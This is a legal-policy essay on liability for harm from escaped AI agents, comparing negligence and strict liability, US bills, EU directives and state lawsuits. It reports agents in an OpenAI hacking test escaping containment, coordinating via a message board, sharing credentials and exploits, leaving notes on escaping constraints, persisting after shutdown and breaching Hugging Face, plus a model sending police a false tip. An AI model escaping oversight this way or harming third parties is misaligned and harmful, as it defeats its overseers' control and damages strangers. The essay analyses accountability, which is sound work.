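The two rules have different effects when a court cannot tell whether the developer was careful. Suppose the developer could spend another $20 million a year on experienced engineers to read the agents' logs closely and follow up anything odd, and this would cut the chance of an escape from 0.5% to 0.2%. The expected saving is $30 million, so the extra care is worth paying for.

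A court can check years later whether a company had a containment system. Judging whether the engineers read the logs attentively, or whether a manager who received a puzzling message should have asked one more question, is much harder. Suppose this extra care would cost the company $20 million and reduce its expected damages under strict liability by $30 million. The company would then gain $10 million by taking the extra care under strict liability, but nothing under negligence if the court can't judge whether it did.

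| What the developer does | Yearly chance of the accident | Yearly cost to the developer under negligence | Yearly cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Containment | 0.5% | $40 million | $90 million |
| Containment and close reading of the logs | 0.2% | $60 million | $80 million |

Under negligence the cheapest choice is to stop at containment, and under strict liability it is to do both.

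OpenAI's handling of the warnings in late May is a fair example, because nobody drew the right conclusion in time. Outsiders often can't see lapses like this, but lawyers in American civil cases can demand a company's internal messages, and OpenAI has published a good deal about its own mistakes. So the advantage of strict liability shrinks as more of a company's conduct is recorded in writing.

Weil identifies a related weakness in negligence law that matters more for AI than for barges. A negligence case usually depends on whether the defendant failed to take a specific precaution. The precaution that would have prevented harm from a frontier model may not exist yet, and a court is unlikely to blame a company for not having invented it. A company that has to pay for every accident has a reason to fund research into new precautions.

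Shavell also argues that negligence gives careful people no reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do. A careful driver who doubles the distance he drives will, on average, hit twice as many people through no fault of his own. Under negligence he pays for none of these accidents, so he has no reason to consider them when he decides how far to drive. Similarly, a court in a negligence case considers how carefully a developer ran its agents, but seldom whether it should have run so many.

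To continue the example, after the developer has taken both precautions, there is still a 0.2% chance each year of a $10 billion loss, or $20 million in expected annual harm. Suppose the testing programme is worth $15 million a year to the company after the costs of running it safely. Under negligence, the company keeps the programme going because the $20 million falls on other people. Under strict liability, it cancels or shrinks the programme.

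Cancelling is right only if the programme benefits nobody but the developer. Tests such as ExploitGym can also give the public warning of what a model can do, and under strict liability a company pays for the harm it does to strangers but isn't paid for the benefits. The developer would still cancel a test worth $15 million to itself and $30 million to everyone else.

Liability also affects how much care victims take. A business that is sure of compensation has less reason to secure its servers well, and Hugging Face chose how to secure its own. Shavell's solution is to combine strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, so that a careless victim recovers nothing. Developers and victims then both have reason to take care, as they do under a negligence rule. The remaining difference is that strict liability makes developers consider how many agents to run, while negligence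 makes potential victims consider how much of their business to put online. Few businesses can stay off the internet to avoid stray agents, so strict liability seems the better choice for accidents of this kind.

The figures here are invented, and nobody could produce reliable ones for a real frontier model. That affects both rules. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to form a view of the probability to decide what the company should have done. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only the loss and its cause, and the developer has to estimate the probability, which it may do badly.

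### Weil's proposal

Weil proposes strict liability for harm from frontier models and thinks courts could impose it without a new law. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual modern test, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use. Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models meets this test because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe.

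A judge could easily decide that strict liability doesn't apply. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but a very large number of people use them, and a court would have to decide whether the relevant activity is training or use. The damage at Hugging Face was to data and credentials, which may not count as physical harm. A statute could settle both points in a sentence, which is probably the best reason for supporters of strict liability to go to Congress instead of waiting for the courts.

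The more unusual part of Weil's proposal concerns disasters so large that no victim could collect. A developer can ignore damages it could never pay, so ordinary compensation gives it too little reason to prevent these disasters. Weil would charge developers in advance for the risk of such a disaster, by adding punitive damages (money on top of the victim's actual loss) whenever a smaller accident shows that the company was running that risk.

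Suppose that each year a type of failure has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 million a year from the accidents and $10 million a year from the disaster. If courts award only compensation, the developer expects to pay $2 million a year and ignores the other $10 million. To make the developer expect to pay the full $12 million, a court would have to add $100 million to the award after each accident, because a 10% chance of paying $120 million is an expected payment of $12 million.

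American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the example is five times the compensation, so it might survive. If the chance of the disaster were one in 100,000, the same method would give an award of $1 billion, or 50 times the compensation.

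The method also needs someone to judge whether a risk is one in a million or one in 100,000, which no expert can do with any confidence. It works only if smaller accidents come first and share their causes with the disaster. The Hugging Face escape looks like the sort of case Weil has in mind, since a similar escape into a power grid could have done far more damage. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, to help cover losses they could not pay for themselves.

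### The bills in Congress

The main American proposals and the two European directives differ in who can claim, what that person has to prove, and who pays.

| Measure | Who may claim | What they must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Consumers and businesses | A lack of reasonable care, a defect, a missing warning or a broken warranty, and harm that resulted | Developer, and in some cases deployer |
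| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | Victims of hacking; federal and state prosecutors also have a role | For a developer: it should have known the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Operator, developer or both |
| CLAIM Act draft | People harmed by AI agents, including third parties | The draft aims to make proof easier than it is now | Developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Third parties | An unintended action by the model that harmed them | Developer |
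| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals, not companies | A defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions | Manufacturer, or an importer or other business in its place |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Individuals and companies | Fault; courts could then presume that it caused what the system did | Whoever was at fault |

The oldest of the American bills is the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Its main provision would classify AI systems as products. This would allow product liability claims and encourage companies to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes separate sections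 on developers and deployers, a right to sue in federal court, and limits on contract terms that restrict liability. Those limits would help only customers, because other people harmed by an AI system would not have signed a contract.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* sets out four grounds for a claim against a developer:

- a defective design
- a failure to warn
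- a breach of an express warranty, meaning a promise the company made about its product
- an unreasonably dangerous defect that was present when the system went into use

The law firm notes that the drafters borrowed partly from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes legislation for the states. This origin is unexpected because many in the AI industry would see the bill as hostile, but it fits the sponsors' claim that businesses would benefit too. The sponsors say in the bill's findings, on Congress.wiki, that unpredictable liability endangers small businesses as well as the public, and that a federal standard would give developers more certainty.

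The AI LEAD Act is labelled a product liability bill, but much of it is close to negligence. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, which opposes the bill, quotes the bill's rule that developers are liable when their failure to use reasonable care causes harm. Claims about a design are also close to negligence when they rest on a reasonable alternative, though the bill gives a second route to such claims. Only claims about unreasonably dangerous defects come near to strict liability. In the arithmetic above, a developer facing mainly claims close to negligence would build the containment but have little reason to pay for close reading of the logs.

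The bill defines harm broadly, including emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour. Hawley presented it as a way for parents to sue over products that hurt their children, and Reason connects it with two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming close relationships with chatbots. Hugging Face could try to use the bill, since it covers harm to businesses. But the main model in the attack was a research prototype, so a court would first have to decide whether running it internally counted as putting it into use.

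The approach has spread to a draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which uses almost the same headings for its part on developer and deployer liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply product liability to AI through state law. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered the model, an exception that matters most for open-weight models. It also authorises joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The hotel whose reservations an agent deleted would not need to work out how much of the fault was the travel agency's and how much was the AI company's.

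Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, responds directly to the attacks of 2026. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it around the time of the September hearing. It would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). 葉 reports that it would do this by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

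An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Roll Call describes the plan Hawley announced the day before the hearing slightly differently, as liability for reckless design and deployment. The difference matters because recklessness means ignoring a known danger, while a company that "should have known" may only have been careless.

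The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already allows some victims of hacking to sue for their losses, but since 2001 it has barred claims over negligently designed software. The civil part of the Hawley–Murphy bill would let victims bring a very similar claim when the software is an AI agent.

Hugging Face would have a good case against OpenAI as a developer. OpenAI knew its models might be able to hack, because it was running the test to measure that ability. The argument would be about safeguards, and Hugging Face could point to the missing monitoring and the warnings in late May. A claim against OpenAI as the operator would be harder, because the company would say it didn't know what the agents were about to do.

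The bill's criminal provisions would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers for hacking offences, including attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Ohm warned senators that prosecutors must prove intent under some existing hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human offenders in mind. The bill's rule for developers avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what the company should have known, but prison is a severe penalty for carelessness and is likely to meet resistance.

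Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described a case at the hearing that shows why the bill treats operators and developers separately. An AI model guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. A person had chosen the target, so the operator is the natural defendant, and the developer would be liable only if its safeguards had been unreasonably weak. When nobody chose the attack, as in July, an operator's knowledge is much harder to prove, and the claim against the developer becomes the important one.

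Representative Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is about compensation. The press release carried by Targeted News Service presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm done by their agents. According to Wu, the draft clarifies when developers are liable.

A law could make it easier to sue developers in several ways, which would create different incentives. It could state that developers owe a duty of care to strangers, so that victims would not have to argue the point in every court. This would create only the incentives in the negligence column of the table. The law could also require the developer to prove that it was careful. This would be fairer to a victim like Hugging Face, because the developer holds the logs, and it would give the developer a reason to take precautions that it could document. To encourage precautions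 that it could not document, and to influence how many agents it runs, the law would have to make the developer pay even if it had been careful.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a provision they call ambitious. They mention no need to prove carelessness. If the final text requires no such proof, it will be the closest of the American proposals to the rule that Shavell's argument supports, at least for harm to strangers.

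It also fits the July attack better than any of the other bills do. The agents harmed Hugging Face, a third party, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The description applies whether or not a model is on sale. The three organisations whose systems Claude entered could probably claim against Anthropic too, without first working out what the testing company Irregular had done wrong.

The word "unintended" will need a careful definition. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a competitor's price list by any means, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. The user wanted the list and may not have cared how the agent got it. The developer could have to pay for all of the damage or none of it, depending on whose intention counts and how specific it has to be.

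The draft would combine this liability with government safety standards and evaluators inside the companies. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says states could go further than the proposal, so a state could add wider liability. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the liability provisions followed that timetable and Congress passed the bill early in 2027, victims could not bring claims under it until the second half of 2028.

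### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed two liability laws together in September 2022, and only one has survived. Both were directives, which member states have to write into national law.

The AI Liability Directive would have kept the ordinary requirement of fault but made it easier to satisfy. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system to behave as it did. This would have helped a victim who could prove that a company skipped a test but not that the test would have changed what the model later did. The proposal covered businesses as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

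The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts may consider its ability to keep learning after release.

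Several rules make these claims easier to bring and prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

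The directive's limits matter a great deal for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property or data that they use only for professional purposes. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. An AI developer might well argue that nobody could have used current science to predict what its model did.

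A claim by Hugging Face under the directive would fail because Hugging Face is a company. It would also fail because the servers and data were for business use, and probably because OpenAI had never placed the main model on the market. The directive would do much more for a family whose home assistant deleted their photographs. The withdrawn directive would have helped Hugging Face more, though the company would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

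Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that members of the European Parliament including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss now say that neither ordinary people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm. Benifei wants a renewed European approach to AI liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

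Virkkunen can point to the new powers of the Commission's AI Office, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand information from developers and fine them. Uuk said that the office had already questioned companies about their safety practices. But these powers are meant to prevent damage, and a fine under the AI Act would not compensate a business whose servers an agent had broken into. That business would still have to rely on the ordinary negligence law of whichever country heard its case.

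## The case for relying on existing law

In the United States too, a business that an AI agent has attacked can already sue under ordinary law, and the Trump administration considers this a better safeguard than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI "czar", also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. President Donald Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

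Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, describes Bessent's testimony as a warning not to exempt AI companies from liability. According to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Bessent's position is that the government would not be the companies' "liability shield". Relying on lawsuits works only if Congress leaves people free to bring them, so a generous safe harbour would undermine this policy more than a new liability law would.

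### Why old law might be enough

Courts have often applied old principles to new machines. Donald MacPherson was injured because his Buick had a defective wooden wheel. In 1916 the carmaker argued that it owed him nothing because he had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court held Buick liable anyway, and other states followed, though no legislature had passed a law on the point. Paul Ohm wants Congress to adopt strict liability for AI, but he told the Senate hearing in September that courts could already hold AI companies to account under state tort law and federal consumer protection law, because the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, Roll Call reports.

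Courts also judge events that have already happened, so they don't have to predict them as legislatures do. In 2025 California's legislators tried to describe the events that would matter, but none of their four clauses covered the best-known escape of an AI system so far. Negligence law has an advantage over nearly every statute and bill on the subject because it has no computing threshold or list of incidents. It applies to research prototypes, small developers and outside testers such as Irregular as well as to models on sale to millions.

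Relying on existing law requires no new agency. Judges, federal regulators and 50 state attorneys general already apply it, and the regulators and attorneys general can demand internal records from a company they are suing or investigating. If a judge gets the law wrong, other courts can decline to follow the ruling, while a badly drafted statute stays in force until legislators agree to change it.

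But courts act only when someone knows of a harm and thinks it worth suing over. Lawsuits therefore depend on information that they don't produce on their own. The administration seems to have noticed this, because it began demanding reports in October.

### The demand for immediate disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI that Trump had set up, made the demand on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The group said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that it would not tolerate late notification. Eastland describes the threatened consequences as unspecified.

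No general federal statute backs this demand. Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found only narrower duties to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents and to tell people when their personal data leaks. Neither duty obviously covers a false tip to the police, and the investor rule did not apply to Anthropic, which was not yet publicly traded in October. A government that is also a large customer can pressure a company in other ways. Still, developers could not have told from the statement which incidents to report, to whom, or how many days "immediately" allowed.

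Some of this may become clearer by 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches and hacks. According to a White House account, the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Without a new law or rule, companies' use of Michael's system would be mostly voluntary, as is their compliance with the safety accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September, which Trump calls "morally binding".

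### Could Hugging Face win a negligence case?

The July attack is a good test of the administration's view because the facts are unusually well documented and the victim did nothing to cause it. Negligence is mostly a matter of state law, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's rules are a reasonable place to start, though a court might apply another state's.

Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. Since 1872, California's Civil Code has made people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care, even if they have no contract with the injured party. OpenAI also created the danger itself by running agents that could hack, with the usual filters off. If the agents had injured someone or wrecked a machine, a court would almost certainly find a duty. It is less clear whether a court would find one for financial losses, which courts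 treat differently.

The evidence that OpenAI breached its duty is much stronger. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what the company saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring detected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut the agents down |
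| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network for openings | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of an internal software tool | Made partial fixes over two days and resumed the test on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert, then confirmation that its models had attacked Hugging Face | Shut the research models down on 23 July, but found one copy still running on 29 July |

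About 1,200 agents had turned the internal tool into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including credentials and ways to exploit software. Their attack on Hugging Face began within days of the test resuming. The precaution to weigh under Judge Hand's formula was keeping the test off until someone understood what the agents were doing. The resulting delay for OpenAI seems a small burden compared with the risk of letting hundreds of capable hacking agents onto the internet.

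OpenAI could reply that this is hindsight. Its staff had seen agents misuse an internal tool, not attack another company, and no other developer had established a better way to contain them. Hand dealt with a similar defence in 1932, after two tugboats without working radios missed a weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried such radios, but Hand found the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A jury could reach the same view of AI laboratories, especially since the agents had already reached the internet in May.

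The case for causation also looks fairly strong. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 5 July, these agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when another person's deliberate act led to the harm. For example, a homeowner who leaves a ladder outside is not usually liable for what a burglar does with it. But no outsider intervened in July, and a court is unlikely to treat an agent that OpenAI was running on its own computers as one. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's security was weak. In California, that would reduce the award without defeating the claim. If Hugging Face lost $2 million and a jury assigned it 20% of the fault, it would recover $1.6 million.

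Causation will be harder to prove in most future cases. OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own, but a victim whose logs show only traces of an unknown agent would have nobody to sue.

Compensable loss is the doubtful element. American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. It held that the gas company did not owe local shops compensation for the income they lost after thousands of residents moved out. The judges worried that such claims would have no natural limit, since every shop's suppliers and employees had lost money too.

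Hugging Face is in a better position than those shops, because the agents entered its own machines. It would argue that a server it had to rebuild is damaged property. OpenAI would answer that the hardware still worked and that Hugging Face had only spent money on staff and consultants. Courts have disagreed about whether victims can sue over purely financial losses. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected negligence claims by banks that had lost money after hackers stole card data from the retailer TJX. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue their employer over stolen personal data, even though their losses were purely financial.

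Hugging Face's users would have a weaker claim than the company itself. Many had to spend time changing their access keys, and their losses look much more like those of the shops near the gas leak. The same problem could arise if an agent disabled a large cloud provider. Most of the damage would probably be lost sales at thousands of businesses that use the provider. Negligence law might make the developer pay to repair the servers but leave the businesses with nothing, so the developer would pay for only a small part of the damage. Judges could extend the law to cover such losses, but they have had good reasons not to.

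### Anti-hacking law when nobody meant to hack

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking victim that loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue for the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring its systems, which is the kind of cost Hugging Face had. The victim does not have to show physical damage. This would be a much better claim than negligence on the question of loss.

The difficulty, which Ohm raised at the Senate hearing, is proving intent. The relevant offences require that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, or knowingly sent it something harmful and intended the damage. No employee of OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. Courts normally base a company's intent on what its employees intended, and an AI agent is not an employee. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but a prosecutor would have to persuade a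 court to treat a model's written reasoning as the company's state of mind, which would be a large step.

Gabriel Weil has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is too strong as a general statement about liability, because a negligence claim does not require intent. But it fairly describes the gap in hacking law, which the Hawley–Murphy bill is meant to close.

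The requirement that access be unauthorised raises a different problem. In July the agents used stolen credentials and software flaws, so they plainly had no permission. But anyone may fill in a visa application on the State Department's website or send the police a tip. When Anthropic's models did these things, the harm came from what they submitted, so a law against unauthorised entry is of little use.

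Intent may become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Merken and Scarcella suggest that the Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. That argument would have been difficult before the first escape, but it is easier to make against a company that has seen its agents escape many times and repeats the same test with the same safeguards. Even then, the company might know that agents sometimes escape without being nearly certain that they will break into someone's computer.

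Nguyen and colleagues think words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" make this look harder than it is. They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals, deliberately loosened the rules for some work and chose to resume the test. An investigator who first asks why the model behaved as it did may end up helping the company present the attack as strange and unforeseeable. They would start with the test environment's design and managers' decisions, and treat the attack as a conventional failure of safeguards.

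This is good advice for a negligence case, because a court has to judge people's conduct, and every entry in the table's right-hand column is something people did or failed to do. But Nguyen and colleagues go further than the evidence when they say nothing suggests that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI tried partial fixes on 5 and 6 July, and the agents still got out. Their argument also doesn't solve the problem with hacking law, because a manager who carelessly restarts a test has made a decision that matters but has not intended a break-in.

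### What regulators and states have done

Consumer protection statutes give public authorities an easier route than hacking law does. They forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, often without requiring proof that anyone meant harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal statute, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Merken and Scarcella explain that the agency could act against a company that concealed known dangers or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

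The FTC has used this power on new technology before. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed it to pursue the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security, although Congress had passed no general law on the subject. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, so it seeks an order requiring the company to change its practices, then seeks fines if the company disobeys. Another appeals court threw out such an order in 2018 because it required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable security programme without defining "reasonable". An order to contain AI agents "reasonably" could fail for the same reason, and there is not yet an agreed standard that is more exact.

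The states acted sooner. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve evidence and asked it to stop tests that push its models towards advanced hacking until it could show it had them under control. They also quoted press reports of earlier warnings, including notes in which an AI agent told later agents how to escape OpenAI's constraints. A letter like this doesn't force a company to do anything, but it makes it much harder for the company to say later that nobody had objected.

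Alabama then opened an investigation into OpenAI under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries in Montana, Florida and California, and one by a Senate subcommittee. The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under the state's consumer protection statute and common law.

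### California's lawsuit

California went furthest in using existing law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two general statutes, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which is almost as old as the state. California also has a law written for frontier AI, but Bonta found the general statutes more useful for this case, which makes it a strong example for supporters of existing law.

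The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, when it had removed protections, broken its own internal policies and missed signs that agents were escaping. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and some of the facts are disputed. For instance, the complaint says OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, while OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

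A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a large number of people. Classic examples are a polluted river and a blocked road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. California courts have applied nuisance law broadly before, and in 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. But the paint was already on people's walls, whereas the danger from OpenAI's tests lies mainly in future escapes. The 80 incidents help the state show that the danger is continuing, though OpenAI can point to its new controls to argue that little remains for a court to stop.

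*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law caps at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated by counting each of the company's deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants. Such penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face might receive nothing even if California won.

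OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone's news agency that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta show that other companies do have the same problem, but that is a weak defence against an accusation of misleading the public.

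The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and accuses it of withholding details of other incidents. If that is right, even the attorney general of OpenAI's home state has not obtained a full account under existing powers after several weeks of trying. A law that required a report on each incident would have given the state some of those details without a subpoena.

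Four days before Bonta sued, four private advocacy organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They ask for a court order and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. The court may not consider that argument, because since 2004 private parties have been able to sue under the law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in 2023 for organisations that spend staff time fighting a practice, and the groups will probably rely on that decision.

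### What the cases could settle, and when

California's suit could establish whether a developer deceives the public by describing insecure test environments as secure. It could also decide whether repeated losses of control amount to a public nuisance. If they do, every city and county in the state would have new grounds to sue developers. A trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts, but a decision on appeal would bind those in California.

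Setting a precedent takes years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over the implants in 2016 and won at trial in early 2020, and the case ended in 2023, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. If the OpenAI suit moves at the pace of the Johnson & Johnson case, the law on the company's conduct in July 2026 will be settled in about 2033. A judge can order interim changes much sooner, and companies often change their practices as soon as someone sues them. The suit may therefore affect how OpenAI runs its tests long before it produces a precedent.

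OpenAI could also settle. A settlement might bring detailed commitments on monitoring and containment within a year or two, but it would bind only OpenAI and leave the legal questions open for everyone else. Neither California's suit nor the advocacy groups' suit rests on negligence, so neither is likely to decide whether a developer must pay for a stranger's cleanup after an agent escapes. A victim would have to bring that claim, and a victim with losses as small as Hugging Face's has little reason to spend years in court.

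## The AI industry's objections

Most of the industry's arguments against these laws date from 2024, when companies fought a California bill called SB 1047. Its author was Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and many of its supporters now say the events of 2026 have proved them right. The companies no longer agree with one another about what the law should be.

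### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it, or comparably grave harm. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm.

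The penalties were much larger than those in SB 53, which have a maximum of $1 million. If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million.

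OpenAI opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), as did Google and Meta. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, objecting especially to penalties before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended it, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

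In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. The first objection is nearly the opposite of the industry's, since meeting it would have meant regulating more companies. It is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which uses the same computing threshold.

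SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

### The veto after the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026 Wiener told Mission Local that the people who had dismissed SB 1047's warnings had been wrong. He believes the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

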